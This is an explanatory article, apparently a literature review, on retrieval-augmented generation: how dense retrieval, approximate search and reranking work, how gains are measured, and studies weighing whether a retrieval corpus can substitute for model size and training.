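# Retrieval-augmented generation as a source of capability gains in language models, and how far the gains depend on the corpus

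## How retrieval-augmented generation works and how its gain is measured

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program looks through a body of text, called the corpus, for passages relevant to a question and adds the best ones to a language model's prompt before the model answers. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't change. RAG often raises a model's scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), but researchers disagree about where the gain comes from.

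Lewis and Perez named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They contrasted parametric memory, the facts a model can state from its weights alone, with non-parametric memory, the text it can look up. Their models needed further training to use the retrieved passages. Most later systems skip that training and put the passages in the prompt. Shao, He and colleagues note in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024) that this works even when the user has no access to the model's internals.

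The corpus is distinct from the pre-training data, the text the model was first trained on. The two can overlap heavily, and much of the disagreement is about what retrieval adds when they do.

### One exam question, step by step

MMLU Pro, a benchmark of exam questions, includes one about hash tables. A hash table stores each record at a place that a program computes from the record's key, such as a name or a number. This makes finding a single key very fast, but leaves the records in no useful order. The question asks which of eight tasks a hash table does not help with. The answer is range search, which means finding every record whose key lies between two given values.

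*Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (Lyu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) shows the top-ranked passage for this question at each stage of its system's search. The system's corpus, CompactDS, holds 639 million documents, including filtered web pages, educational texts, academic papers and forum posts.

Most of the work happens once, before anyone asks a question. A program splits the documents into 1.9 billion passages of 256 words each. An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, here a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The embeddings take up more than five terabytes, too much to fit in an ordinary server's memory.

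When a question comes in, the same model embeds it, and the retriever looks for the passages whose embeddings have the largest inner product with the question's. To compute an inner product, it multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the results. Exact search does this for every passage in the corpus, while approximate nearest-neighbour search skips nearly all of them. *The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes a common design that sorts the N embeddings into K clusters in advance. At question time, it compares the question with the K cluster centres, then only with the contents of the P nearest clusters. If the clusters are of equal size, that takes K + P·N/K comparisons, and the total is smallest when K is the square root of P·N. For 1.9 billion passages and, say, 100 clusters visited, this minimum is about 870,000 comparisons, compared with 1.9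 billion for exact search.

Compression also saves memory. The index splits each embedding into pieces and stores each piece as the number of the closest entry in a small catalogue. With both techniques, Lyu and colleagues fitted their index into 456 gigabytes and got results in under a second.

However, the approximate search misses some passages. The usual measure is recall, the share of the true nearest neighbours that the search finds. Lyu and colleagues measured a recall of 0.82 and 0.80 for the top ten on two parts of the corpus, so the search missed roughly one in five of the closest passages. To compensate, they use the approximate search to fetch up to 1,000 candidates. They then compare the question with those candidates exactly, using uncompressed embeddings produced by a larger model and stored on disk.

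For the hash-table question, the top result from approximate search alone was a passage about choosing a function that spreads keys evenly over the table. This is on topic but doesn't help answer the question. Exact search among the candidates brought up some textbook exercises, one of which explains how compilers use hashing to look up identifiers, but that rules out at most one wrong option. Passages like these, which are close to the question in wording and subject but don't help answer it, are called hard negatives.

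An optional last stage is reranking, in which a slower and more accurate model rescores the candidates. Lyu and colleagues prompt the language model itself to read the question with each candidate and grade the candidate's helpfulness from 1 to 10. After reranking, the top passage stated that hashing "is not appropriate" for finding keys in a given range, which answers the question. Reranking can also make the results worse. On a physics question about hydrogen in the atmosphere of the star Sirius, exact search had found a solved problem almost identical to the one in the exam, but the reranker replaced it with general background.

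The k best passages, three or ten in most of these experiments, then go into the prompt in reverse order, so that the best one is closest to the question. For MMLU Pro, five worked sample questions come between the passages and the question. The language model that answers is called the reader.

Lyu and colleagues also ran an oracle reranker, which has access to the correct answer. It computes how much each candidate passage raises the probability that the reader model assigns to that answer, and keeps the passages that raise it most. Because it needs the answer in advance, it could not be deployed, but it helps estimate how much passage selection could still improve with the same corpus.

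### Why search takes two kinds of model

If a model that reads question and passage together judges so much better, it may seem odd to use anything else. The reason is cost. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, define the similarity of a question q and a passage p as

sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p),

where E_Q and E_P are the models that embed questions and passages. The passage's embedding does not depend on the question, so a machine can compute it once and reuse it for every question that anyone ever asks. For 21 million Wikipedia passages, this preparation took 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors, plus 8.5 hours to build the index. After that the system handled 995 questions a second.

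An index for keyword search, the older method, took about half an hour to build. Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question, usually with the BM25 formula, and it does poorly when a passage expresses the same idea in different words. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, where the helpful passage uses the word "villain".

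A cross-encoder, the usual type of reranker, reads the question and the passage as a single text, so each word of one can affect how the model interprets each word of the other. Its processing of a passage therefore can't be reused for another question, and the model has to run again on every passage for each new question. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) reports that matching one new question against 40 million stored ones would take more than 50 hours with a cross-encoder, and a few milliseconds with embeddings and a good index. Hardware has improved since, but the computation a cross-encoder needs still grows in proportion to the number of texts compared.

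The retriever therefore cuts the corpus down to a short list, and the reranker works only on that list. In the system that *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes, the list has 30 entries, and the computation needed for reranking depends on that number, not on the size of the corpus. Reranking can still account for most of the waiting time. On a collection of page images, *RidgeRank* (2026) reports 60 milliseconds for the retriever alone and 6,765 milliseconds with a full cross-encoder.

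In *Qwen3 Embedding*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) built both retrievers and rerankers on one family of language models. The embedding model processes a text and outputs its final internal state as the embedding. The reranker receives the question and a passage in one prompt, and its score is the probability that the next word is "yes" relative to the probability that it is "no".

An embedding-based retriever compresses each passage into a vector before it receives the question, and the number of dimensions in that vector limits how many different sets of passages it can return. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the dimensions needed. If every possible set of k passages out of n is the top result for some question, with each passage in the set scoring at least 2γ above every passage outside it, then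 the number of such sets cannot exceed (1 + 1/γ)^d, where d is the number of dimensions. Each set requires its own question vector, these vectors must lie at least 2γ apart, and a d-dimensional ball can hold only a limited number of points at that spacing. With γ = 0.1 and a billion passages, the bound is 81 dimensions for k = 10, well within what retrievers have, but 6,177 for k = 1,000, more than the 4,096 of the largest embeddings in research use.

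The theorem alone therefore doesn't prevent embeddings from retrieving the handful of passages that go into a prompt, but actual embedding models fall far short of the limit it sets. Weller and colleagues wrote 46 short documents listing things that a person likes, and questions such as "who likes apples?" that each had two correct documents. The best embedding models put fewer than 60% of the correct documents in their top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all the documents and questions together, made no mistakes. Keyword search came close to a perfect score on a larger version of the test, but on the small one it lost almost 90% of its score when synonyms replaced the original words. The test is designed to be hard for embeddings, because nearly every pair of documents is the correct answer to some question. Real exam questions are easier for them, and how often this weakness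 leads to a wrong answer has to be measured.

### The benchmarks

Studies of retrieval use three kinds of test. Tests of factual recall are the closest to what retrieval was designed for. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches whose answers annotators found in Wikipedia, and TriviaQA consists of trivia questions with answers from the web. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of short factual questions that have a single undisputed answer and were chosen because models at the time often got them wrong. A passage that states the fact is usually enough to answer a question in any of these tests.

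Broad exams test both recall and reasoning. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from college physics to professional law. MMLU Pro covers 14 disciplines, requires more reasoning and offers up to ten options per question, so random guessing scores about 10%, compared with 25% on MMLU.

The hardest group of benchmarks tests science and mathematics. GPQA contains 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written to be difficult for non-experts even with unrestricted use of the web. GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that most experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. MATH consists of competition problems, including some from the AIME, an American invitational contest for secondary-school students that is also used as a separate benchmark. A retrieved passage rarely contains the answer to one of these questions, and usually supplies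 at most a theorem, a method or a similar problem with its solution.

Gains can only be measured coarsely on a small test. Each question on GPQA Diamond counts for about half a percentage point, so a three-point gain means about six more correct answers.

### Points and relative gain

The retrieval gain is a model's accuracy with retrieval minus its accuracy without it. Lyu and colleagues used retrieval to raise the MMLU Pro accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, from 39.8% to 53.1%, a gain of 13.3 percentage points. The paper's abstract reports the relative gain of 33%, which is the 13.3 points divided by the starting score. They used 1,400 questions, enough that a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

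Gains in percentage points and relative gains can rank the same results in opposite order. In the same experiments, Mistral 7B went from 32.6% to 42.8%, and Qwen3 8B from 49.4% to 60.6%. Qwen3 gained more in points (11.2 against 10.2) but less in relative terms (23% against 31%), because it started higher. These two gains appear in the paper as "+10.2%" and "+11.2%", although they are points, while the percentages in its abstract are relative. Some studies use a third measure, the compute multiplier, which is how many times more training a model without retrieval would need to match the same model with it.

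### An accounting of the gain

A simple formula separates the things that can go right or wrong:

accuracy with retrieval = h·a + (1 − h)·b

Here h is the share of questions for which the search finds a useful passage, a is the reader's accuracy on those questions, and b is its accuracy on the rest, where it has only useless passages. Retrieval helps if overall accuracy, ha + (1 − h)b, exceeds the accuracy without retrieval. The cases below are invented.

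| Invented case | Without retrieval | h | a | b | With retrieval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless passages do little harm | 50% | 0.4 | 80% | 45% | 59% | +9 points |
| Useless passages mislead | 50% | 0.4 | 80% | 25% | 47% | −3 points |
| A stronger reader | 75% | 0.4 | 85% | 72% | 77.2% | +2.2 points |

The first two cases differ only in b. The search is equally good in both, and the reader benefits equally from a useful passage. When b drops below 30%, the losses on the 60% of questions with useless passages outweigh the gains on the other 40%. Llama 3.1 8B showed such a loss on the biology questions of GPQA, where its score fell from 47.4% to 39.7% with three passages from CompactDS, although this is a difference of only six questions out of 78. With ten passages, the score returned to 47.4%.

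Published results seldom give h, a and b separately, but those of Karpukhin and colleagues (2020) permit a rough estimate. Their reader could only copy its answer from a passage, so it failed whenever no passage contained the answer, and b was zero. On Natural Questions, their retriever placed a passage containing the answer in the top 20 for 78.4% of questions and in the top 100 for 85.4%, compared with 59.1% and 73.7% for keyword search. Final accuracy was 41.5% with their retriever and 32.6% with keyword search. Dividing each accuracy by the corresponding shares puts a between 44% and 55%, which means the reader failed on about half of the questions for which the search had found the answer. The true value of a is probably higher, since a passage can contain the right words by accident without helping to answer the question.

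The formula also shows what limits the gain. The corpus sets the maximum value of h, because a search can't find a passage the corpus doesn't contain. The quality of the search determines how close h comes to that maximum. Both a and b depend on whether the reader can use a good passage and ignore a bad one. The gain is measured against the reader's score without retrieval, which is higher for the stronger reader in the table, so that reader gains little from the same search.

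These limits are hard to tell apart in practice. Shao and colleagues found that on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, a larger corpus mainly helped the weakest of their models. They suspected two causes, a shortage of medical text in the corpus and the amount of reasoning the questions require, which would mean that h and a were both low. The formula is also a simplification, because ten passages can include a useful one among several hard negatives, and the questions that the corpus covers best may be the ones the reader would have got right anyway.

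This last possibility bears on where the gain comes from, which researchers have explained in three ways. On the replacement view, which Shao and colleagues support, the corpus supplies facts that a larger or longer-trained model would have stored in its weights, and does so with less compute. Others hold that retrieval adds to what the model learned in pre-training, so the model gains from it even after extensive training. On the recovery view, retrieval gives back what the model read in training but did not retain.

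## The case that retrieval can replace parameters and training

The case for replacement is that storing a fact in a model's weights takes parameters and training, while adding it to a corpus takes only some disk space and one run of the embedding model over a passage. If a question asks only for a fact, the language model just has to recognise the answer in the passage, and small models can do that. On this view, much of the extra size and training of larger models goes to storing facts, so a small model with a large corpus should match a larger one at lower cost.

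### The cost of memorising a fact

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, derive a minimum for the memorising side. They treat a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthplace" and "Germany". A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) possible settings. If models of this size are to be able to memorise any table of facts, there must be at least one setting for every possible table. With |N| names, and |V_a| possible values for each attribute a, taking logarithms gives

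P ≥ (|N| / b) · Σ_a log₂ |V_a|.

The number of parameters therefore has to grow in proportion to the number of facts. In their experiments, each invented person has one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, or about 31 bits of information per person. Earlier measurements they cite put the practical capacity of language models at around 2 bits per parameter, so a model would need roughly four parameters for each of these facts. The small models they trained needed about eight per fact to recall 95% of the table.

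A model that looks facts up does not need more parameters to handle more facts. Houliston and colleagues prove that a transformer, the standard design for language models, needs at most eight blocks of layers to copy a name from the question into a database query and copy the result into its answer. The size it needs depends on the number of attributes, not on the number of names or values. When they trained small models with a database, those that saw fewer than about 1,000 facts memorised them and failed on new databases. With more facts, the models learned to write queries, and the size they needed stopped growing. Houliston and colleagues also found that teaching pre-trained models to use a lookup tool works better than training new facts into their weights.

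This proof sets both h and a to 1 in the accounting formula. The database holds every answer, the questions follow a fixed template, and a correct query never returns the wrong entry. Searching web passages is much less reliable. The proof also shows only that a suitable model exists, not that training will find it.

When a large model can't answer a factual question, a lack of room is a less likely reason than the fact appearing too rarely in its training data. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold nearly 2 billion facts like those in the experiment. The usual references for the effect of rarity are *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal and colleagues, 2023) and *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen and colleagues, 2023). *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as showing that recall depends on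 a model's size and on how often the fact appeared in training, so models capture rare facts poorly.

Feldman and colleagues report scores for SmolLM2, a family of small open models. Accuracy on TriviaQA rises from 14.7% with 135 million parameters to 45.1% with 1.7 billion. On PopQA, a benchmark from Mallen and colleagues that concentrates on little-known people and things, it rises only from 18.9% to 24.0%, although the larger model was also trained on more than five times as much text. If extra parameters and training improve accuracy on rare facts so little, a corpus that mentions each of those facts once or twice has an advantage.

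### Early systems

The first systems based on this idea built retrieval into training. REALM (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) made search part of pre-training, and RAG (Lewis and Perez, 2020) followed in the same year. Both searched Wikipedia. RETRO (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) retrieved text from a corpus of 1.7 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) and processed it through additional attention layers. Atlas (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) used Wikipedia again and was designed to learn new tasks from a few examples.

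Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, credit REALM and RETRO with showing that retrieval during training can reduce memorisation and improve generalisation. Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Less LLM, More Documents*, make a bolder claim, describing the results of RETRO and Atlas as showing that a fairly small model with a very large corpus can outperform a much larger model without one.

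Shao and colleagues point out that the RETRO team used its trillion-token corpus only to test how well the model predicted text, and switched to Wikipedia for question answering. The corpus was also private, so other researchers couldn't easily check how much its size contributed.

### The trillion-token test

Shao and colleagues ran the main early test in 2024. Their corpus, MassiveDS, holds 1.4 trillion tokens, about 1.2 trillion from general web pages and the rest from books, scientific papers, encyclopaedias, forums, code, mathematics and biomedical articles. The readers came from four families of open models: Llama 2, Llama 3, Pythia and OLMo. Each received the top three 256-word passages, followed by five worked examples and the question.

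The researchers wanted to measure how accuracy changes with corpus size, but indexing many corpora of different sizes would have taken too much computation. Instead, they indexed everything once, retrieved 1,000 passages per question, and discarded passages at random. Keeping each retrieved passage with a probability of 1% has almost the same effect as searching a random 1% of the corpus, because about ten of the 1,000 remain and the prompt uses only three.

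The results on factual recall were consistent with the view that retrieval can replace parameters and training. Retrieval from the full corpus raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 64.1% to 77.0% on TriviaQA and from 26.6% to 34.6% on Natural Questions. With a corpus of fewer than 100 billion tokens, it beat both Llama 2 13B and the newer Llama 3 8B, neither of which used retrieval. Accuracy on both tests was still rising at the largest corpus size.

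On the broader exams, MMLU and MedQA, retrieval did not lift a smaller model above a larger one. The same 7B reader gained 3.5 points on MMLU, reaching 49.3%, and 2.8 points on MedQA, reaching 39.4%. Shao and colleagues attribute this to too little suitable text in the corpus and questions that require too much reasoning. If they are right, retrieval can replace parameters and training only for questions that a passage can answer almost by itself.

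Shao and colleagues also compared accuracy at equal amounts of training computation. Pythia and OLMo suited this comparison because their developers had released copies of the models saved at intervals during training. They treated each copy as a model trained on less text, paired it with corpora of various sizes, and plotted accuracy against the total computation used for pre-training and indexing. For any given amount of computation, the most accurate combinations used retrieval. On the two factual tests, Pythia, trained on at most 300 billion tokens, followed nearly the same curve as OLMo, trained on up to 2 trillion tokens of better text. On MMLU and MedQA, Pythia stayed close to random guessing with or without a corpus.

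The saved copies are an imperfect substitute for models trained to a smaller budget, but Shao and colleagues lacked the resources to train every combination from scratch. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of a run. A copy saved halfway has missed that stage, so it probably scores below a model planned for that length, with or without retrieval. Shao and colleagues conjecture that a corpus stores facts more efficiently than parameters do, provided the reader model is capable enough to use what it retrieves.

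### Where the saving comes from, and what it leaves out

Indexing takes little compute because a small model processes each passage once. The retriever in MassiveDS has 177 million parameters and runs only a forward pass, which turns the text into an embedding. Training a language model also requires a backward pass to compute how to change each weight, and the language model is usually much larger than the retriever.

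By a common rule of thumb, a forward pass takes two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training takes six. Indexing a token with this retriever therefore takes about 0.35 billion operations, while training a 7B model on the same token takes 42 billion, or 120 times as many. Indexing the entire corpus takes about as much compute as training a 7B model on 12 billion tokens. This adds 0.6% to the training compute of OLMo 7B, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, it adds more than a quarter, so the advantage shrinks for the smallest readers.

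The comparison counts only the cost of training. Every question also requires a search and a longer prompt, and three passages of 256 words add about 1,000 tokens. Under the same rule of thumb, a 7B model with passages needs less computation than a 13B model without them only if

7 · (L + 1,000) < 13 · L,

where L is the number of other tokens that the model reads and writes. That requires L to be above roughly 1,170. For a bare question and answer of 100 tokens, the smaller model with its passages does almost six times as much work as the larger model, before counting the search. Caching and better hardware can change these figures, but a developer who answers billions of short questions may lose more on each answer than retrieval saved in training. Shao and colleagues acknowledge the extra cost and leave it to later work.

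### How much corpus makes up for a smaller reader

Ning and colleagues avoid part of this problem by giving passages to every reader model, large or small. They divided 264 million English web pages from the ClueWeb22 collection into 12 equal parts and tested five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on corpora of one to 12 parts. The reader always received the best eight chunks of text. Searching took negligible computation compared with writing the answer, and they estimate that the 0.6B model needs less than a third of the 1.7B model's computation per question. This estimate excludes the memory and disk access that search requires and the resources needed to build the index.

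Their measure, n*, is the smallest number of parts a smaller model must search to match the next larger model searching one part. It can match on either exact match, which requires the right answer string, or F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. The table shows the published values. The numbers in brackets, calculated from the paper's detailed results, are the parts needed to match on both scores. WebQ, the third benchmark, consists of questions from Google's search suggestions.

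| Smaller and larger reader | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | 6 (7) | 10 (11) | 9 (never) |
| 1.7B and 4B | 3 (3) | 7 (9) | 4 (never) |
| 4B and 8B | 2 (2) | 2 (2) | 3 (never) |
| 8B and 14B | 2 (2) | 2 (2) | 1 (2) |

For models with at least 4B parameters, doubling the corpus improves results on Natural Questions and TriviaQA about as much as moving up one model size. The smallest models need far more text to match the next size up. On WebQ, the result depends on the lenient definition. With all 12 parts of the corpus, the 1.7B model still has a slightly lower F1 than the 4B model with one part, and the 4B model never reaches the 8B model's exact-match score. According to the paper's introduction, a 1.7B model with four times the corpus outperforms a 4B model, but this is not true on TriviaQA.

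The comparisons also restrict the larger model in each pair to the smallest corpus. When both models use the same corpus, the larger one stays ahead in nearly every case. On Natural Questions, the 8B model with all 12 parts of the corpus has an F1 of 48.7, just below the 48.9 that the 14B model reaches with three parts. Extra text can substitute for a larger model when the larger one is unaffordable, but someone who already has the text would still gain by switching to a larger model.

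This substitution also has a limit. After about five parts of the corpus, Ning and colleagues found no gain from adding another that they could distinguish from zero. Most of the benefit came from the first part, which let a reader model answer between 16.2% and 20.6% of the Natural Questions items it had gotten wrong without retrieval. The second part added only 2.8 to 4.4 points.

A larger corpus helped mainly by making it more likely that one of the eight chunks contained the answer. The ratio of newly answered questions to this coverage stayed roughly constant. In the accounting formula, more text raised h and left a about the same. The ratio was highest for the 1.7B and 4B models, near 42%, and lower for the 14B model, which Ning and colleagues take as a sign that mid-sized models use passages more efficiently. However, the ratio divides success on the questions a model failed without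 retrieval by coverage over all questions. The 14B model fails fewer questions without retrieval, and answers to those are probably harder to find, so its lower ratio may have little to do with how well it uses passages.

### Readers that never learned the facts

ClueWeb22 may overlap with Qwen3's pre-training data, as Ning and colleagues acknowledge, and MassiveDS consists largely of the kinds of web text that developers train models on. The models in these tests may therefore have seen the answers in training, and the retrieved passages may only have helped them recall those answers. Retrieval can fully replace training only if a model can use facts that it never learned.

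*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that retrieval can replace parameters and training. To make open-weight models safer to release, the researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text on a hazardous area of biology. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about that area and about as well on everything else. When the prompt included a passage with the answer, they answered well. This is a weakness for safety, because a search tool can restore the knowledge that filtering removed, but it is what we would expect if retrieval can replace training. The test was easy, though, because the passage always contained the answer and the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the passage at hand. The filter also removed less than a tenth of the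 documents, so the models still had most of the background that helps in reading a scientific abstract.

Zhao and colleagues go further and keep facts of every subject out of the weights. They call the result a limited-memory language model. An annotating model first goes through the training text and marks each fact as an entity, a relation and a value, for example Napoleon, birth date, and August 15, 1769. The triplets go into a database, 54.6 million of them from a Wikipedia corpus of 3 billion tokens. In the training text, a database lookup now precedes each fact. The training loss, the error that training reduces, is

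L(θ) = − Σ_t m_t · log p_θ(x_t | x_<t),

where p_θ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token x_t after the tokens before it. The factor m_t is 0 for tokens that the database returns and 1 for all others. The model is therefore never rewarded for predicting the returned value, only for asking the right question and continuing the text once it has the answer.

Models trained in this way predicted held-out Wikipedia text better than ordinary models of the same size trained on the same text. The 2025 version of the paper, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, reports that a model with 382 million parameters trained this way scored 31.9 on FactScore, which asks for short biographies and checks each statement in them. An ordinary model of that size scored 14.0, and Llama 2 7B, about 18 times larger, scored 34.0. On T-REx, a test of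 completing factual statements, the lookup model scored 58.1 and Llama 2 7B scored 60.5 when the right word could appear anywhere among the first five. When the first token had to be right, the lookup model scored 34.6, the ordinary small model 34.5 and Llama 2 7B 44.4, so the lookups added almost nothing by this measure.

The same paper compares the method with standard RAG on a GPT-2 model of 355 million parameters. The limited-memory model scored higher on biographies, 23.9 against 20.1, but RAG scored much higher on T-REx, 75.8 against 58.7. Zhao and colleagues suggest that RAG did better there because whole Wikipedia articles cover more than a table of triplets. The scores for GPT-2 without retrieval come from OpenAI's original release, which was trained on different data, so this comparison is looser than the others.

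Feldman and colleagues replaced the triplets with free text. Their model, Co-LMLM, emits a special marker where a fact is needed, and its internal state at that marker serves as the search embedding. The database returns the closest entry, usually a short phrase, and the model continues writing from there. The largest version has 360 million parameters, and its standard database holds about 240 million entries from Wikipedia.

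| Model | Training tokens | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 360M | 90 billion | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 |
| Co-LMLM, 360M | 90 billion | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 |
| Co-LMLM without its database | 90 billion | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7B | 11 trillion | 45.1 | 24.0 | 2.1 |

Without its database, Co-LMLM scores below the ordinary model on all three tests, which is good evidence that the facts are stored outside its weights. With the database, it scores more than twice as high on PopQA as a model with almost five times the parameters and over 100 times the training text. On TriviaQA, whose questions are about better-known things, the larger model scores higher. This fits the argument from rare facts, which is that ordinary training works reasonably well for facts the web repeats often and a lookup helps most with the rest.

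The SimpleQA Verified score is about level with GPT-4o mini's and above Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Both are much larger commercial models that their developers have since replaced. The benchmark is meant to measure the facts stored in a model's weights, so this comparison is between a small model with a database and large models without one. It shows how small a model can be and still answer factual questions when it can look up the answers, but the large models could have used search as well.

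Co-LMLM matched ordinary models of its size on general tests of language understanding, so leaving out the facts did no visible harm there. Most of its errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong entry, and very few from misusing a correct one. It sometimes failed to search when it should have, and forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points. Adding standard RAG to Co-LMLM helped further. Feldman and colleagues have tested the method only on small models and mainly on the kind of facts Wikipedia contains, and have yet to work out how to keep the database usable after further training changes the model's internal states.

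## The case that retrieval adds to what pre-training has taught

A retrieved passage is useful only to a model that can make sense of it. To answer a question from a page about hash tables, the model has to know the vocabulary, find the relevant sentence and work out what it implies for the question. It learns to do this in training. People who think retrieval adds to pre-training conclude that a corpus can't simply replace training. How much a passage helps depends on what the model has already learned, so no fixed number of retrieved tokens is worth one training token.

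The accounting formula shows how the gain could rise with training and then fall. If c is the accuracy without retrieval, the gain is h·a + (1 − h)·b − c, and training raises a, b and c together. As an invented example, suppose the search finds a useful passage for half of the questions. A barely trained model might have a = 30% and b = c = 25%, and gain only 2.5 points because it can do little with a good passage. After more training, it might have a = 70% and b = c = 40%, and gain 15 points. A very well-trained model with a = 90%, b = 78% and c = 80% would gain only 4 points because it already knows most of the answers. Researchers would need to compare models that differ only in size and amount of training to find out where real models stand.

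### A scaling law with a term for retrieval

In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained six models and used the results to fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and training. The models use the design of OLMo 2, an open model family, and have between 30 million and 3 billion parameters. They were trained on up to 100 billion tokens from DCLM, a public collection of filtered web pages. The three smallest received up to 150 training tokens per parameter, and the 3-billion-parameter model received up to 25.

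The researchers drew the corpora from DCLM text that they had kept out of training, except in a separate comparison that used text the models had seen. The largest corpus held 20 billion tokens, and each smaller corpus was a subset of the larger ones, so only the size varied. For every question, the retriever supplied the top five passages, each 900 tokens long. The law covers nine benchmarks. Most are multiple-choice tests of school science or everyday reasoning, and two, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, test factual recall.

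The error in the law is the perplexity of the right answer. This is exp(−m), where m is the average log-probability that the model gives to each token of the right answer. A model that gave every such token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect model would have 1. The law is

L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C · (N/10⁹)^(−δ) · ((D/N)/10)^(−ζ) · log(1 + ηR/10⁹),

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the corpus. P(N, D) is the perplexity without retrieval, which follows a standard form:

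P(N, D) = A · (N/10⁹)^(−α) + B · (D/10⁹)^(−β) + L₀.

Perplexity falls towards the floor L₀ as the model and its training data grow. A and B set how much it can fall as each grows, and α and β set how fast it falls.

Everything after the minus sign in the law is the reduction due to retrieval. C is the scale of this reduction for a model with 1 billion parameters and 10 training tokens per parameter, because the factors containing δ and ζ both equal 1 for that model. The constant η sets how quickly the reduction increases as the corpus grows, and on several benchmarks the reduction levels off early. If δ is positive, smaller models get a larger reduction, and if ζ is positive, less-trained models do. Negative values have the opposite effect.

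If δ and ζ were both zero, the reduction would depend only on the corpus. A 30M model and a 3B model would benefit equally from the same corpus, whatever their training, and the effects of training and retrieval would add up. Singh and colleagues tested this additive version on results left out of the fit. Its predictions were off by 7.04% on average, compared with 6.29% for the full law, which did better on all nine benchmarks. A law with no retrieval term was off by 9.24%. The benefit of retrieval therefore depends on the model, and more on its size than on its training per parameter, but the additive version captures most of the effect on perplexity.

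### Smaller models gain more in likelihood, larger ones in accuracy

When the researchers fitted the law to perplexity, retrieval mostly helped smaller and less-trained models more. They then fitted it to the error rate on the six multiple-choice benchmarks where this gave stable results. Both exponents were negative on all six, so larger and better-trained models gained more, which reverses the perplexity pattern on five of them. The fitted values of ζ lie between −0.47 and −0.92, so ten times more training per parameter multiplies the accuracy gain by roughly three to eight.

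Both results can be true because perplexity depends only on the probability of the right answer, while accuracy depends on whether the right answer is more probable than every wrong option. In the invented example below, each answer is a single token.

| Invented case | Right answer | Best wrong answer | Perplexity | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, no retrieval | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1,000 | Wrong |
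| Small model, with retrieval | 0.4% | 0.8% | 250 | Wrong |
| Large model, no retrieval | 4.0% | 4.4% | 25 | Wrong |
| Large model, with retrieval | 4.8% | 4.0% | 21 | Right |

The small model picks up the topic of the passage, so every answer on that topic becomes more likely, including wrong ones. Its perplexity falls by 750, but it still gets the question wrong. The large model uses enough of the passage's content to give the right answer the highest probability, even though its perplexity falls by only 4.

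Singh and colleagues also used an intermediate measure, the Brier loss, which compares the probabilities of the options after rescaling them to add up to 1. Each exponent had the same sign as it did for accuracy on five of the six benchmarks. The reversal therefore appears once the wrong answers enter the calculation, and doesn't come from scoring each answer as right or wrong.

Perplexity also makes gains in weak models look large. If retrieval doubled the probability of every right answer for every model, perplexity would halve for all of them, a drop of 500 for a model that starts at 1,000 and of 5 for one that starts at 10. The fit would give a positive δ even though the passages had helped both models by the same factor.

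Emadi (2026) shows in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* that whether more of one resource makes another more valuable can depend on how systems are scored. If the score is the product of two resources, b₁·b₂, more of one makes the other more valuable. The score −1/(b₁·b₂) ranks systems in the same order, but with it, more of one resource makes the other less valuable. Researchers who claim that retrieval helps small models more or less than large ones therefore have to state which measure they used.

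For most purposes accuracy matters more, because a user never sees an answer's probability. The accuracy results support the view that retrieval builds on training, but the gains are small. The largest fitted C is 0.0023, for the easier of the two ARC sets of school science questions. If η is at most 10, its upper limit in the perplexity fits, a 1B model with 10 training tokens per parameter would gain at most about 1.2 percentage points on that set from a corpus of 20 billion tokens.

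### What a retrieved token is worth in training tokens

Rescaling a score does not change how much of one resource makes up for a lack of another, as Emadi also points out. Singh and colleagues calculate such an exchange rate. They take the perplexity that a model reaches with retrieval and use the law to find D_eff, the amount of training at which the same model would reach it without retrieval. The exchange rate is

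σ = (D_eff − D) / R,

the number of training tokens that each token in the corpus replaces. If a model trained on 10 billion tokens does as well with a corpus of 2 billion as it would have done after 16 billion tokens of training, σ is 3.

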